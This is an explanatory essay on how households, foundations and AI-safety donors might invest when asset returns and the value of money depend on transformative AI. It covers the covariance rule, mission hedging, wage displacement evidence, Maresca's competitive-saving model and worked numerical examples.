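# How to invest when asset values depend on transformative AI

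## What the investment problem is and the finance it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that affects economic growth, work or human survival on a very large scale. Its arrival would move the prices of many assets, including shares in chip makers and AI developers, government bonds and land. It would also change how useful money is, and money would be useless if no one survived. A clerk who loses her job to software needs her savings more than one who keeps hers. A foundation that funds AI safety research might find its grants urgent in one future and useless in another.

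The investment problem is how a household, a foundation or an employee of an AI company should divide their wealth when the returns on assets and the value of money both depend on how AI turns out. The value of money here means how much good one more dollar does its owner, or the owner's cause, in a given future. Investors therefore have to consider this value as well as which assets will earn the most. The arithmetic that combines the two is short, but most of the difficulty is in estimating the inputs.

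### A two-future example

Suppose that only two futures, A and B, are possible, that they are equally likely, and that a dollar provides 3 units of benefit in A and 1 in B. An investor can put one dollar in asset X, asset Y or cash that earns nothing. An asset's return is its gain or loss over the period as a share of the price paid.

| Holding | Return in A | Return in B | Average return | Expected benefit per dollar |
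|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +60% | −20% | 20% | 2.8 |
| Y | −20% | +60% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Cash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |

In future A, X turns the dollar into $1.60, and each of those dollars is worth 3, which makes 4.8. In future B, X turns it into 80 cents, worth 0.8. The average is 2.8. The same calculation for Y gives 2.4 in A and 1.6 in B, an average of 2.0. Cash gives 3 in A and 1 in B, also an average of 2.0.

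Y earns 20% on average but is no better than holding cash. It gains when an extra dollar is of little use and loses when one is very useful, and with these numbers the benefit of the gains and the harm of the losses cancel exactly. An investor who ranked the three holdings by average return would put X and Y level, both well ahead of cash.

Future A can be either the better or the worse future. The essay *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* points out that a donor gains from returns that rise and fall with the good a dollar can do, which is different from how well the world is going. A dollar might be worth three times as much in A because a disaster is close and research could still avert it, or because things are going well and a cause finally has excellent projects to fund. The calculation is the same in both cases. But if the investor has the two futures the wrong way round,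 so that a dollar is worth 3 in B and 1 in A, X scores 2.0 and Y scores 2.8.

### The covariance rule

Call the value of money v, and let R be what one dollar in an asset becomes by the end of the period (1.6 for X in future A, 0.8 in future B). The investor wants the largest average of R × v. Split each of the two into its average and its deviation from that average. Multiplying them out gives four terms. Two of these pair an average with a deviation, and since deviations average to zero, both vanish. What remains is the product of the averages plus the average product of the deviations, and that last quantity is the covariance:

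expected benefit = average of R × average of v + covariance of R and v

For X, the average of R is 1.2 and the average of v is 2, so the first part, the product of the averages, is 2.4. In A, the return is 0.4 above its average and the value of money is 1 above its own. In B, both are below their averages by the same amounts. Multiplying the two deviations gives 0.4 in each future, so the covariance is 0.4 and the total is 2.8. For Y, the deviations have opposite signs, so the covariance is −0.4 and the total is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0. Cash has the same return in both futures, so its covariance is zero and its benefit is 1 × 2 = 2.

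Covariance is the correlation between two things multiplied by the volatility of each. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely they move together. Volatility is the typical size of an asset's swings around its average return, measured by the standard deviation, and is 40 percentage points for both X and Y. Another asset, W, also gains 60% or loses 20%, but on a coin toss unrelated to AI. It has the same average return and volatility as X and Y. Its correlation with the value of money is zero, and its score is 2.4, halfway between those of X and Y.

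So volatility alone does not make an asset good or bad to own. Cochrane's *Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, the opening chapter of a finance textbook, has the same result for market prices. If a payoff is unrelated to how much investors value an extra dollar, it offers no extra expected return for its risk, however volatile it is. This holds for small purchases, but the coin toss would matter a great deal to someone with all their wealth in W.

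The example makes X look like a better hedge than a real asset would be. With only two futures, any two quantities that vary have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, so every asset looks like a perfect hedge or a perfect anti-hedge, while real assets fall in between. The essay *When to diversify?*, which applies the rule to donors, cautions that a model with two scenarios cannot in general match all the averages, volatilities and correlations an investor cares about.

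The same essay divides the covariance by the average value of money, which gives a figure that an investor can add to an ordinary return. For X that is 0.4 ÷ 2, or 20 percentage points on top of the 20% it earns. Realistic figures are far smaller. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, an essay with data up to 2022, put the correlation between a simple basket of AI shares and AI progress at 0.3 at best, the volatility of the basket at 25% a year, and the volatility of AI progress at between 4% and 20%. If the value of money rises in proportion to AI progress, as in that essay's main model, multiplying the three gives between 0.3% and 1.5% a year. *When to diversify?* gives similar figures, with some investments above 1% a year, compared with ordinary expected returns of 0% to 15%. A gain of that size is worth having, but it is easy to lose to fees or poor diversification.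 These estimates may also be too low, because yearly changes in AI progress are a poor guide to a sudden shift in which the value of a dollar triples.

### Diminishing value, borrowing and short selling

The scores in the table hold for a small purchase. As an investor's wealth in some future grows, an extra dollar there does less good, because the investor funds the most pressing needs (or the best grants) first. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Risk aversion, written γ, measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. In the form economists most often use, that value is proportional to wealth raised to the power −γ. Doubling wealth halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1, cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2, and to a sixteenth if γ is 4.

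Suppose an investor holds only cash, and a dollar is worth 3 to them in A and 1 in B. Moving all of it into X raises their wealth by 60% in A and lowers it by 20% in B. If γ is 2, another dollar of wealth is then worth about 1.2 in A and 1.6 in B. The investor should still buy more X, because each extra dollar in X gains 60 cents in A and loses only 20 cents in B. If γ is 4, another dollar of wealth is worth about 0.5 in A and 2.4 in B, so the 20-cent loss outweighs the 60-cent gain and the investor has bought too much. The best holding of X is about 77% of wealth when γ is 4 and about 167% when γ is 2, which would require borrowing. For real assets, investors can estimate the right amount with a position-size formula.

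Two techniques let an investor do more than simply buy assets. One is leverage, which means borrowing to hold more of an asset than one's own money would buy. The investor then also earns the excess return, which is the asset's return minus that of a safe asset, on the borrowed part. If borrowing costs nothing in the example, an investor who holds two dollars of X for each dollar owned gains 120% in future A and loses 40% in future B. The average excess return and the volatility both double, so leverage enlarges the position without improving its return relative to its risk. At five dollars of X for each dollar owned, the investor loses everything in future B.

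Short selling means borrowing an asset, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. The seller profits if the price falls, which amounts to holding a negative quantity of the asset. An investor could sell a dollar of Y short and put the proceeds into X, at no upfront cost. The trade gains 80 cents in A and loses 80 cents in B, so its average profit is zero. But its expected benefit is half of 0.8 × 3 minus half of 0.8 × 1, which is 0.8. It is well worth doing, at least on a small scale, because it moves money from the future where a dollar is worth 1 to the one where it is worth 3.

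### Two reasons to buy AI shares

People who recommend AI shares to anyone worried about AI often conflate two arguments. The first is a bet on mispricing: other investors underestimate AI, so the shares are cheap and their price will rise when those investors catch up. The second is that the shares are a hedge, because the owner will need money more in the futures where AI shares soar. A hedge is an asset held because it pays more in futures where money is worth more to its owner, whatever its average return. In the covariance rule, a belief about mispricing changes the average return, while the covariance term captures the hedge.

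A hedge can be worth buying at a fair price. X still pays $1.60 in A and $0.80 in B, but its price can now vary. If most investors value a dollar equally in both futures, they will pay $1.20 for X, its average payoff, and at that price it earns the same on average as cash. For an investor who values a dollar at 3 in A and 1 in B, the payoff is still worth 2.8, or about 2.3 per dollar spent, against 2.0 for cash. X beats cash for this investor at any price below $1.40, so they should buy some even between $1.20 and $1.40, where they should expect to lose money on it.

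Cochrane uses insurance as the extreme case of an asset that pays when its owner is poor. Homeowners willingly pay a premium that exceeds the average payout because the money comes after a fire, when they are poorer.

The fair price of an asset depends on who else is buying it. Suppose every investor valued a dollar three times as highly in A. They would bid X up to $1.40, at which it loses about 14% on average, while Y stayed at $1 and still earned 20%. Every holding would then score 2.0 per dollar, so nobody would gain by shifting a little money from one to another. The market's weight on a dollar in each future is called the stochastic discount factor. It is high where investors are poor and zero where money is useless. A fairly priced hedge therefore suits an investor whose own weights differ from the market's, such as someone whose wages are unusually exposed to AI, or a foundation whose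 cause barely affects other shareholders. If enough investors have the same fear, the hedge's price will already include the cost of the insurance. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models such a market, in which households pay extra for AI shares as partial cover against losing their consumption to AI.

Now suppose an investor buys X at $1.20 as a bet on mispricing. This investor values a dollar equally in every future but thinks A has a 60% chance, while the market price implies 50%. The investor therefore expects a payoff of $1.28, a gain of nearly 7%, which is real only if the investor's odds are right. The bettor sells at a profit once the market's odds reach 60%, but the hedger has no reason to sell until it is clear whether A will happen, or until a dollar no longer looks more useful in A.

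The two motives can conflict. AI shares could be overpriced and still be a hedge, in which case an investor has to judge whether the protection is worth the cost. They could also be cheap but pay off mostly in futures where their owner is already rich. Evidence about one motive is therefore not evidence about the other. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* usually found the next dollar better invested in a well-diversified portfolio with leverage than in the hedge. The paper set aside whether AI shares are a good buy in general, so its finding counts against the hedge for donors but doesn't address whether the shares are mispriced.

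### Where the idea comes from

The starting point in finance is Robert Merton's 1969 portfolio problem of how much an investor should consume and how to split the remaining wealth between shares and a safe asset. In 1973 Merton let investment opportunities change over time, which gave investors a reason to hold assets that protect them against such changes. Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, worked out how prices behave in a simple economy of identical consumers. Breeden (1979), in *An Intertemporal Asset Pricing Model with Stochastic Consumption and Investment Opportunities*, then reduced Merton's many risks to one by showing that an asset's expected excess return is proportional to its covariance with total consumption. Consumption matters because money is worth more to people when they are consuming little. *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), from the prize committee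 of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, describes the stochastic discount factor as this value of money in each state of the world.

This theory has a poor record of describing actual markets. In the best-known failure, described by Cochrane, American shares returned about 9% a year after inflation over fifty years and treasury bills about 1%, while consumption barely fluctuated. For the theory to explain that gap, investors would need a γ of 50, far above what most economists find believable. The covariance rule still holds, because it is an identity about averages and doesn't depend on what investors are like. But the failure casts doubt on any attempt to infer the market's weights on different futures from consumption data.

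Philanthropists came to the idea later. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2015) gave the name "mission hedging" to a strategy in which a charitable endowment buys shares in firms it opposes, so that it has more to spend when those firms do more harm. From 2018, writers in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good per dollar, extended the strategy to other causes, including AI. They later adopted the broader term "mission-correlated investing" for any strategy that gives a donor more money when donations achieve more.

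## What money is worth to a household in different AI futures

A household that invests for itself benefits from money by spending it, so the value of an extra dollar depends on how much the household can already afford from wages, assets and state payments. The table describes six futures for a household that lives mainly on wages and has some savings in shares and bonds.

| Future | Wages | Shares and other claims | Value of an extra dollar |
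|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress or an AI bust | Much as now, with layoffs if there is a recession | AI shares fall and may pull down others | Near today's, higher for anyone laid off |
| Boom in which wages hold | Rise | Rise | Somewhat below today's |
| Boom with displacement | Fall, perhaps to nothing | Rise | Far above today's for people with little capital |
| Sweeping redistribution or loss of property rights | Fall or disappear | Mostly lost | Low if public payments are generous, very high if there are none |
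| Material abundance | Hardly matter | Could rise enormously | Close to zero |
| Extinction | None | Worthless | Zero |

A bust is possible because much AI investment is running ahead of use. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp climb in data-centre investment, based partly on expected future demand, while most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If that demand failed to appear, AI shares would fall and some of the people who build and supply data centres would lose their jobs. Someone with most of their savings in AI shares would lose money just when a dollar was worth a little more to a household than usual.

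The two booms differ in who receives the extra income. *Displacement* means a fall in a household's income or consumption because AI takes over its work, even as total output rises. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models households that cannot fully insure their earnings. In its unfavourable case, low-skilled workers are heavily exposed to automation, chances of retraining are poor, automation soon makes equipment obsolete, and ownership is concentrated. In its favourable case, productivity grows faster, automation makes skilled workers more valuable, and exposure and obsolescence are lower.

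A boom with displacement makes money worth more to some people and less to others. If γ is 2, a dollar becomes worth four times as much to a clerk whose consumption halves and a quarter as much to a shareholder whose consumption doubles. If the two consumed the same amount before the boom, a dollar is now worth sixteen times as much to the clerk as to the shareholder.

The fourth future covers two very different events. A government might tax away most of the gains from AI and pay everyone an income, so investors would lose their assets but have little need for them. Or whoever controlled the AI might stop honouring old claims and pay nothing in return. Few ordinary investments would then still pay out, even though a dollar would be extremely valuable to a household.

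### Why extinction and abundance matter little to a selfish portfolio

In a future where money is worthless, an asset's payoff adds nothing to the asset's expected benefit. For example, a fund that grew tenfold just before everyone died would have done its owner no more good than cash.

Abundance has a similar effect, because people who already have nearly everything gain little from having more. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. If γ is above 1, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit. Jones sets the scale from American figures, which put the value of a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With a γ of 2, well-being is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. Well-being is therefore 6 today, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to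 7. An extra dollar is worth 1/c² of what it is worth now, so at 55 times today's consumption it is worth about one three-thousandth as much.

The risks worth taking depend heavily on γ. In one of Jones's cases, each year of 10% growth brings a 1% risk of extinction. People with a γ of 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while people with a γ of 2 should stop once they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

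Investors can't ignore abundance as completely as extinction, because returns could be enormous. Suppose a share rises 55-fold in a future where its owner also consumes 55 times as much. If γ is 1, a dollar invested in the share is worth as much to the owner as a dollar spent today. If γ is 2, it is worth only 1/55 as much. Money would also keep more of its value if it still bought something scarce. Jones treats longer life as the main exception to the ceiling, since extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. If life-extending treatments were for sale but expensive, even very rich people would want more money.

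With those exceptions, investors who care only about their own household should choose a portfolio for the futures between extinction and abundance. Suppose an investor puts the chance of extinction at 20%, of abundance at 30% and of displacement at 10%. If they set aside the first two, displacement makes up a fifth of the remaining probability, and it gets still more weight because money is worth more in that future. Educating Silicon's *Investing for the Singularity*, a 2024 blog post, also sets aside extinction and an AI that shares its surplus with everyone, then looks for investments that suit a world where property and markets survive.

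### Wages as an asset exposed to AI

For most people of working age, future pay is worth more than all their savings. Someone who expects to earn $60,000 a year for another 25 years has future wages worth about $1.04 million today, discounted at 3% a year. If they also have $150,000 in savings, future wages make up about seven-eighths of their wealth. A permanent 40% pay cut would cost them about $420,000, nearly three times their savings.

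The effect of AI advances on the value of a worker's future wages depends on the job. A clerk's wages may fall, while an engineer at an AI developer may earn more, at least for a time. The engineer already gains if AI succeeds, and so has less need for investments that also gain in that case. A hedge is more useful to the clerk, whose future wages are a large asset that would lose value if AI displaced workers.

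Nicodano, Bagliano and Fugazza, in *Life-Cycle Risk-Taking with Personal Disaster Risk*, model workers who may suffer a rare but severe loss of earning power through disability or long-term unemployment. Uncertainty about the size of the loss leads them to take less investment risk early in their careers, even though most will never suffer one. A clerk worried about AI has the same reason to be cautious about investments in general. Unlike a disability, though, AI that replaced clerks might also raise the price of AI shares, in which case owning those shares would reduce the clerk's overall risk.

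So far, the measured damage to wages and jobs is small. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge the effects on the American labour market small and somewhat mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use to Danish employment records. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

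Young workers are the clearest exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

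Kaymak (2026) found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that American unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find a new job, though they are not losing jobs at a faster rate. A household whose wages are exposed to AI may therefore need enough cash for a longer gap between jobs, whether or not it buys AI shares.

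Exposure to AI alone is a poor guide to who would suffer. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) also estimated how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. They found that 6.1 million workers, about 4% of the workforce, have high exposure and little capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. InvestmentNews' *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds* (2026) describes Boston College research showing that people aged 55 and over in exposed occupations have become more likely to leave their jobs since late 2022, though the researchers do not claim that AI is the cause. Leaving work early gives a household fewer years of wages and makes it depend on its investments sooner.

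These studies measure AI's effects up to about mid-2026. They are weak evidence about what much more capable systems might do to wages, and the displacement future depends on those systems.

Workers expect more harm from AI than has appeared in the data so far. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 American workers. On average, respondents saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years, and those who used AI at work saw a 25% chance. Yet the researchers found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in occupations exposed to AI.

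The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* reports that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income in the coming year, after allowing for income, age and other differences. The brief draws on surveys of American household heads from December 2024 and December 2025. Fear of losing a job usually gives people a reason to save, but these workers may already have been short of money. In 2025, being able to afford less than a year earlier had about twice the effect on expected saving that worrying about AI did.

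The researchers defined saving as income that people neither spend nor invest, so a worried worker who moved money from a savings account into shares could have counted as saving less. The survey covered only expected saving, so it cannot settle whether exposed workers are changing their portfolios, and there is little other evidence on that.

### Maresca's model of competitive saving

If AI takes over paid work, someone will receive the income that used to go to workers. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) asks how households would save if they expected that income to go mostly to people who were already rich.

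The model begins with households that are identical in wealth and beliefs. Each year they decide how much to consume and save. They can save in capital (the equipment and buildings that firms use), which earns a rental return, or in bonds, which are loans to one another. Their γ is 1. Productivity grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives on an unknown date, and by 30% a year after that.

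On arrival, AI also replaces all human labour. The total amount of labour stays the same, which lets Maresca separate the transfer of wages from the effect of faster growth. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth at that moment:

household's AI labour ÷ average AI labour = (household's wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ ÷ average of (wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ over all households

The parameter λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household receives the same amount, as though the state gave each worker an AI replacement and let them keep its wages. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another receives 10% more AI labour. Maresca thinks the value could well be above 1, because control of AI may concentrate among the richest. The formula does not specify whether the wealthy gain control through markets or through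 politics.

A dollar of capital therefore has two benefits. It earns the rental return, and if AI arrives next year it also gives its owner a larger share of AI wages from then on. The second benefit, which Maresca calls the strategic premium, is

p × (λ ÷ k) × discounted sum of future AI wages, each multiplied by the value of money at that time

where p is the chance that AI arrives next year and k is the household's capital. Bonds do not count towards the share of AI labour. If bonds paid only the rental return, every household would want to borrow without limit and buy capital. The interest rate has to rise above the rental return until borrowing no longer looks attractive. Once AI has arrived and the shares are fixed, the gap closes.

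Maresca took arrival dates from two sets of forecasts. One came from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, which put more weight on the next few years. These are the interest rates in the model's first year:

| Importance of wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
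| 0 (no competition) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Almost all of the rise in one-year rates comes from moving from no competition to proportional allocation. Households initially save around 80% of output. The new capital drives down the rental return, but interest rates stay high because households still compete for AI labour. Since everyone saves equally, nobody's share changes. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all households would be better off if they could agree to save less.

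The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. No real population would save 80% of its output, and Maresca calls that prediction extreme. Households disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, if they think about it at all, and many cannot cut their spending much.

Two of the assumptions matter more for an individual saver. The model fixes both the amount of AI labour and the chance of its arrival, so savings cannot pay for more AI or bring it sooner. In reality, savings help fund data centres. If that expands the supply of AI labour, saving affects the size of the supply as well as how it is divided, and the prisoner's dilemma weakens. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) instead treats artificial labour as a source of income that can accumulate.

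The model also assumes that households are identical, so none of them is displaced. If wealth were unequal, a household with half the average wealth would receive half the average amount of AI labour if λ were 1, and at most a quarter if λ were 2. Saving more might not solve the problem. If λ were 4, an extra dollar would get this household at most half as much AI labour as if λ were 1, because the very rich would mostly be competing with each other. The competitive motive to save could therefore be weak for the people with the most to fear from displacement.

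### Would today's ownership survive?

The households in Maresca's model save because they expect wealth to still matter after AI arrives. People disagree about whether it will, and there is no close precedent to go by.

Ownership may last partly because advanced AI would at first depend on things that people already own. Educating Silicon lists chip factories, power plants and factories suited to making robots. Buying or renting them under existing law may be easier than seizing them. Owners would also have money and political influence to defend their claims. If the companies that built the AI kept control of it, their shares could become immensely valuable.

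One reason for doubt, according to the same post, is that a government might not tolerate a company with that much power. If the state nationalised it, citizens of the leading country might receive most of the gains, whatever shares they had owned. Citizenship would then be a better claim on AI income than a portfolio, so the post suggests that investors consider becoming American citizens.

People could also keep legal ownership of assets that lose their value. Educating Silicon expects a very advanced AI to build a new economy alongside the old one. Existing software would become nearly worthless, and chip factories might rise sharply in price until the AI built better ones. Land should hold its value because its supply is limited. If a private company developed such an AI first, people who held only public shares could keep their shares but miss most of the gain.

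All of this is one blogger's reasoning, and nobody can put a reliable probability on it. But investors can still consider which assets would be lost. If a government or an AI took everything, no asset would do better than another, so that possibility, like extinction, wouldn't affect the choice between them. Seizure of only some assets would affect it. A government is most likely to nationalise AI companies when they have become extremely powerful, which is also when their shares would otherwise pay the most. AI shares are therefore a weaker hedge against displacement than their price in a boom would suggest, which is a reason to own other assets too, perhaps in more than one country.

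### Save more or spend sooner

The risk of extinction may not affect which assets to hold, but it does affect how much to save, because a dollar spent today does some good even if the world ends next year. A 1% yearly chance of extinction weakens the case for saving about as much as a return one percentage point lower. Over 30 years, it adds up to a 26% chance that the owner never uses the money. The risk of expropriation also favours spending, but less strongly if some assets would escape, because the owner would still be alive and might badly need them.

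Expecting to be much richer is another reason to spend now, because it gives people less reason to save. In the version of Maresca's model without competition for AI labour, households consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years by running down their capital. This result depends on γ, and Maresca notes that a lower value could lead households to save more instead.

The strongest argument for saving is the risk of displacement. Suppose a saved dollar is useful only in a future where the household's consumption has halved. With a γ of 2, the dollar is worth four times as much there as it is today. If the dollar earns nothing in the meantime, saving it is worthwhile if that future is more than 25% likely. If the investment doubles in value in that future, the threshold falls to 12.5%. With a γ of 1, the two thresholds are 50% and 25%. The true thresholds are lower because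 savings also pay for retirement if AI progress is slow or wages hold.

Households on either side of that threshold should act differently. A clerk with modest savings and no income beyond wages has good reason to save more, and to keep some of those savings in cash in case finding the next job takes a long time. A couple with a secure pension and a paid-off house would lose much less in a displacement future. If they think extinction or abundance is likely within a few decades, they can reasonably spend more now.

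## What money is worth to a philanthropist in different AI futures

The value of money that philanthropists plan to give away depends on how much good the next dollar would do for their cause, since they don't live on the returns. That varies with the size of the problem, the quality of the projects that still need funding, the amount other donors give, and the time left for money to have an effect. A dollar could do ten times as much good in one future as in another, even if the donor would live comfortably in both.

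Donors and households differ most in how extinction risk affects their investments. A household can ignore this risk when choosing between assets, but a donor who funds AI safety research to prevent catastrophes caused by AI cares a great deal about the years just before extinction. If extinction is close but still avoidable, a dollar might do more good than at any other time. The donor needs assets that have risen in value by then, and enough time to sell them and spend the proceeds.

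### Hillebrandt's climate example

Hillebrandt (2018), in *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*, imagines a foundation with $1 million whose only mission is to stop climate change. It faces two equally likely futures, with warming of 1°C or 4°C. In the hotter one, the world has burned more fossil fuel than expected and oil shares have done well. Each $1,000 spent on climate projects there also buys ten times as many years of healthy life as in the cooler one.

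| | 1°C future | 4°C future | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Profit from a diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Healthy life-years per $1,000 spent | 10 | 100 | |
| Life-years gained with oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| Life-years gained with a diversified portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The oil shares earn 30% less on average, yet they let the foundation do 11% more good. With these profits, the hedge does more good only if a dollar does more than four times as much good in the hotter future. The example counts only the good done by spending profits. If the foundation spent its whole endowment, the hedge would still add 300 life-years, but that would be a 0.5% improvement on about 58,000.

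One of Hillebrandt's conditions is that the investment must not help the oil companies grow. On a large stock market it probably won't, because other investors will take the opposite side of the trade, but seed money for a start-up could cause additional harm. Another condition is that the companies must not hedge too much against their own decline, as a German poultry producer did by investing in lab-grown meat.

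Hillebrandt also prefers companies that cause the harm to companies whose profits merely move with it. By that preference, a global health funder should choose tobacco over medical devices. This condition is more doubtful, because the covariance rule does not require causation. Causation is mainly a reason to trust that the correlation will last. Roth Tran suggests that an anti-tobacco foundation could buy shares in a maker of tobacco-related medical devices, which may also profit from smoking but cannot increase it.

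Hillebrandt's most serious caveat for AI is about timing. Oil shares and the value of a climate grant might rise together at first, but the shares could keep rising after it is too late to do much about the climate, while the value of a grant would fall. A donor to AI safety could face the same problem within a few years or even months, if AI shares made their largest gains after the decisions that mattered.

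### What Roth Tran proved

In Roth Tran's model, a foundation invests its endowment. An outside event then changes both the foundation's returns and the level of some harmful activity, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. The main result holds only if an extra dollar does more good when there is more of the harmful activity.

Roth Tran gives two reasons why a dollar might do more good when the problem is larger. Damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat, or spending may remove a fixed proportion of the harm. For example, if $1 million of advertising persuades 1% of smokers to quit, it helps 300,000 people in a country with 30 million smokers and 400,000 in a country with 40 million. But if the money pays for treatment at a fixed cost per smoker, and every smoker who quits counts equally, a dollar does the same good in both countries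 and the foundation has no reason to hedge.

The covariance rule gives the benefit of moving a little money from one asset to another. Roth Tran splits the covariance into a part that comes from the whole market and a part specific to each company. A foundation that trains unemployed people may need money most in a recession, when shares in general are down, so it should hold less of anything that follows the market. The company-specific part makes tobacco shares useful to a lung cancer charity. Ordinary investors diversify away the risks of a single company, but this charity wants some of that risk because the company does well when more people smoke.

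So a foundation that meets the assumption but ignores the covariance will own too little of the harmful company, and one that divests will miss the benefit altogether. The proof does not establish how much to own, and the right amount could be zero if the shares' expected return is poor enough.

The basic model also assumes that the investment does not increase the harm, put off donors or distress the foundation's managers. Roth Tran adds these effects in a fuller version and finds little agreement on their size. In one earlier model that she cites, a polluting company switches to cleaner technology only if green investors account for at least 20% of all investment in it. Most American foundations need not worry about losing donors, since 64% of them received no donations in 2011.

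In an interview for the American Economic Association article *Mission insurance* (2019), Roth Tran called mission hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations". A university's broad educational mission has little to do with climate change, so oil shares would not hedge it.

A foundation that campaigns against smoking might hold tobacco shares so that it has more money when smoking rises. But if its campaigns work, other investors will expect the extra campaigning to reduce tobacco profits, so the share price will rise by less and the hedge will be weaker. Staff might also campaign less vigorously if their salaries depended on tobacco shares. A safety funder that lobbied for slower AI development while holding AI shares could expect both problems.

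### Does faster AI progress make safety donations more valuable?

Roth Tran's assumption is easy to believe about smoking but much less so about AI. Faster AI progress makes safety more urgent, but it also leaves less time to work on it and may make the problem impossible to solve.

*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* distinguishes mission hedging from mission leveraging. Mission hedging means seeking extra returns in futures that are going badly, if money does more good there, which narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes. Mission leveraging means seeking extra returns in futures that are going well, if money does more good there, which widens the gap. It need not involve borrowing. Both strategies increase the expected amount of good. *When to diversify?* gives the hypothetical example of a space enthusiast who funds space governance and invests in SpaceX, because the funding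 would achieve more if the company succeeded.

A safety donor who sees fast AI progress as bad news should buy AI shares as a hedge if a dollar does more good when progress is fast. If a dollar does less good then, the donor should own fewer AI shares than other investors do, or even sell them short. This strategy, called leveraging, gives the donor more money in the slower and safer futures. Four simple models lead to different conclusions about which strategy is better.

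| Model | Effect of faster progress on the value of a dollar | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Value proportional to progress | Rises in proportion | Hedging |
| All-or-nothing outcome | Rises if safety work is on course to be sufficient, falls if it is far behind | Either |
| Ideas drawn from an urn | Rises roughly in proportion | Hedging |
| Money that compounds until AI arrives | Rises slightly or not at all | Ordinary investing |

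The first model is based on causes such as climate change, where a problem twice as large may let each dollar remove twice as much harm. It is convenient because the value of money is then AI progress multiplied by wealth to the power −γ. But AI safety has no obvious equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, so the assumption that the value of money is proportional to AI progress needs some other justification.

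In the all-or-nothing model, which is closer to how many people describe the danger, AI goes well if researchers have done enough safety work by the time it arrives, and otherwise everyone dies. A dollar matters only if it turns too little work into enough. Suppose the amount needed follows a bell curve centred on 100 units, with a standard deviation of 30. If faster AI progress means that researchers complete 130 units instead of 160, the total is closer to the most likely threshold, and an extra unit is about 4.5 times as likely to make the difference. If they complete 40 units instead of 70, the total is further from that threshold, and an extra unit is less likely to make the difference by the same factor.

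Two donors who agree that faster AI is more dangerous could therefore need opposite portfolios. One who thinks safety research is nearly adequate should hedge, while one who thinks it is hopelessly behind should use leverage. Nobody knows how much research is needed, so a donor can calculate very little with this model.

The urn model treats research as a search for one important idea. Researchers draw the most promising ideas first, and any draw could be the one they need. If AI arrives sooner, they make fewer draws, so the last idea they reach is more promising. A donor's contribution is also less likely to be redundant, because someone else is less likely to find the same idea in ten years than in 20. If the chance that a donor's contribution makes the difference is inversely proportional to the time left, halving the time doubles the value of a dollar, as in the proportional rule.

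The urn is a reasonable model of research whose results are useful straight away. It works less well if an idea needs years of testing, or if AI developers need time to adopt it. In the last few months before transformative AI, a donor might fund an excellent idea that no one could use in time.

In the fourth model, the donor keeps the money invested until AI arrives and then spends it, so the arrival date affects only how long the investment grows. At 7% a year, money roughly doubles in ten years and almost quadruples in 20. If AI arrives earlier, the donor has less money to spend, which makes each dollar more useful, but a dollar invested today has also grown less. If γ is 1, the two effects cancel. If γ is 1.5, a dollar invested today is worth about 1.4 times as much if AI arrives in ten years as it is if AI arrives in 20.

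That is a small reason to hedge, and the cost of hedging compounds too. A portfolio that earns 5% a year instead of 7% is 17% smaller after ten years and 31% smaller after 20. With plausible returns and arrival dates for transformative AI, the donor does better with the portfolio that has the best return for its risk.

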